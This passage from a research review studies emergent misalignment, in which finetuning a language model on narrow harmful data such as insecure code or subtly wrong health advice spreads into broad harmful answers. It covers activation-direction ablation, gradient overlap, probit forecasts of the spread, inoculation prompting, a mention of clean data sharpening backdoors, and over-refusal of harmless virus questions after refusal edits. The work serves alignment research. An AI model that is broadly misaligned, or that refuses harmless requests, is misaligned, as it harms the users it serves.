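Before any harmful training, Nadaf compared Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's activations for identical answers when the prompt described the speaker as reckless and when it described them as cautious. The directions that separated the two descriptions were similar across four unrelated subjects. Removing these directions from the activations throughout harmful training reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the reckless-versus-cautious directions to the model before harmful training raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%.

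This shows that the directions affect behaviour, but it doesn't show that a developer can remove the spread while keeping what the narrow training taught. With the directions removed, the model no longer learned the narrow bad advice either. Blocking weight changes along the same directions had no effect on misalignment, so finding a direction in the activations isn't enough to identify which weight changes to prevent.

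The security-course control seems to favour generalisation, because changing the user's purpose mattered more than the code. But changing the request also changes the model's activations and gradients, so overlap inside the model could still explain the result. Nadaf tested this by calculating how the first training step would change the probability of harmful answers to unrelated questions. Insecure code would raise that probability slightly more than the security-course version would, and the difference was about 7% of the effect they shared.

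Other comparisons in the same test count against a simple overlap rule. The first step on ordinary, harmless chat was more closely aligned with harmful answers (cosine 0.023) than the first step on insecure code was (0.019), so the gradient dot product did not rank these datasets by danger. However, the test is weakened because Nadaf's models did not reproduce the difference it was meant to explain. After full training, they gave harmful answers in 1.8 to 5.2% of cases with insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0% with the security-course version.

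Nadaf also expected the number of topics to help distinguish between the explanations. When the same amount of bad data covered four topics instead of one, the probability of harmful answers rose more than separate training on each topic could explain. This doesn't rule out interference, because the linear unit also spreads more after training on four topics. The rate of harmful answers was 26.9% with four topics and averaged 15.4% with one, but the difference was not statistically reliable.

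A 2026 study by Soligo and colleagues, which Zhang and colleagues cite, found that models learn a generally misaligned solution more easily than a narrow one. This is the most direct support for the idea that models generalise towards a simpler rule. The finding does not establish why the general solution is easier to learn, though a strong shared direction is one possible reason.

### Forecasting broad changes

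Several studies measured a model before training and compared the measurements with later changes. Zhang and colleagues used the model's activations on each test question to predict how harmful its answers would be after finetuning. Their predictions explained 20 to 50% of the variation. They also measured how much each question's activations overlapped with those of the training prompts. In a middle layer, this overlap explained 84% of the variation in how closely the internal changes for a question matched those for the training prompts, compared with 26% in the last layer. They did not show that this overlap predicts harmful answers, and the answers used in training also influence what the model learns.

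Nadaf's first-step measurements correlated with later changes on individual questions at 0.77 to 0.80. Most of this correlation arose because the answers to some questions change more easily than the answers to others, whatever the training data. Jin and Ren had similarly found that some documents are easier to forget than others, regardless of the task.

Overlap can also change during training. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that finetuning on an unrelated task may at first move the weights perpendicular to the directions that refusals depend on, and later towards them. If so, zero overlap before training wouldn't rule out later damage to refusals. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) found that harmless data damaged refusals about as much even when it contained no examples whose gradients conflict with safety. It attributes the damage to changes in late layers that disrupt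 how the model turns recognition of a harmful request into a refusal.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, made more accurate forecasts, but they needed results from after training. They finetuned five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers on one topic and measured how often the behaviour appeared on others. They converted each rate to a probit, its position on a bell curve in standard deviations from the centre. A rate of 50% becomes 0, and 97.7% becomes 2. The results then lay close to a straight line:

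probit of the rate on another topic = α + β × probit of the rate on the trained topic.

Each pair of topics had its own α and β, but the five models followed roughly the same line for a given pair. For a model left out of the calculation, the line explained a median of 67% of the variation for unsafe answers and 94% for sycophancy. A developer who already has the line for two topics could therefore estimate the spread from the rate on the trained topic alone, but obtaining that line requires training models and measuring the spread. None of these studies used overlap measured before training to forecast which narrow dataset would cause broad misalignment.

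### Keeping a lesson narrow

Weaker training reduces spread, but the model usually learns the trained behaviour less well too. Mukherjee and colleagues found that changing the learning rate, training length or weight decay mostly moved a model along the same line relating the two. The slope for unsafe answers on any one topic differed by at most 0.13 across weight decay settings and between LoRA and full finetuning.

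Mixing good examples into bad training data can change what the model learns. Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but with code it appeared only when 75% of the examples were insecure. The toxic persona feature was more active at 5% bad data, when the misalignment score was still zero. A score of zero therefore doesn't show that mixing has prevented every internal change. Another reason for caution is that clean data can sharpen a backdoor, as Clarke and colleagues found.

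Inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted behaviour, and developers leave the instruction out when they use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained models on insecure code with an instruction that described the assistant as malicious and evil. The models showed no emergent misalignment under ordinary instructions, but "You are evil" easily brought it out. "You write insecure code" also brought it out to some degree, and even the instruction to write secure code had an effect.

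The linear unit shows how this could happen. Suppose the harmful examples also activate a feature for the instruction, at strength 3. Training then ties most of the harmful behaviour to that feature. On a new topic, the output is 0.29 without the instruction and 0.93 with it. With inoculation prompting, the model still learns the behaviour, but the instruction becomes its main trigger.

Wichers and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, tried to separate two traits. They trained a model on answers that were both playful and brief, with an instruction to be brief. When they removed the instruction after training, the model kept most of the playfulness and almost none of the brevity. Instructions that produced a trait more strongly before training tended to suppress it more afterwards.

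This fits Sun and colleagues' finding that the effects of training on new text spread less when the model already gives that text a high probability, because an instruction that makes a bad answer probable leaves less error for training to correct. It also fits an explanation based on generalisation, because the instruction gives a reason for the bad answer without implying that the model should always behave that way. In practice the instruction may be too weak. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that the prompts it tested for emergent misalignment often failed to produce the bad behaviour, possibly because safety-trained models refuse to follow them.

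### Layers for facts and behaviours

Restricting training to certain layers can change how far the trained behaviour spreads. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only three neighbouring layers, unsafe behaviour spread less if they trained the last three than if they trained the first three. The slope between medical and do-it-yourself advice was 0.37 for the last three layers and 0.63 for the first three.

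The difference matters most when the model has learned the behaviour well. If α were −1 for both sets of layers, a 50% rate of unsafe medical answers would predict a 16% rate on do-it-yourself questions for each. At a 97.7% rate on medical questions, the predicted rate would be 40% for the last layers and 60% for the first. Sycophancy spread equally far from both sets, so the choice of layers doesn't confine every behaviour.

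Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, compared several kinds of learning by training LoRA corrections in the early, middle or late layers of Llama 3.1 8B, or in all layers. For new facts, late layers worked best of the three groups, with 52% accuracy on direct questions and rewordings, compared with 32% for early layers. Training all layers raised accuracy to 90% but made the model more likely to apply the new facts where they didn't belong.

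For behaviours, the model had to learn an action and when to use it. Training only the late layers taught the action almost as well as training every layer (93% accuracy versus 94%). But the model correctly withheld the action only 64% of the time after late-layer training, compared with 86% after middle-layer training and 90% after training every layer. Middle-layer training also worked better than late-layer training for withholding the action in four other models. Different layers therefore seem to suit facts and behaviours, although restricting training to certain layers did not improve locality for behaviours.

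These results appear to conflict with the reduced spread of unsafe advice from late-layer training, perhaps because the tests measured different things. Mukherjee and colleagues counted harmful answers on other topics, while Ramnauth and Scassellati used prompts that closely resembled the target but did not call for the action. A refusal edit needs to leave behaviour unchanged in both cases. Late-layer training might keep refusals from spreading to distant topics and still make the model refuse harmless questions about viruses.
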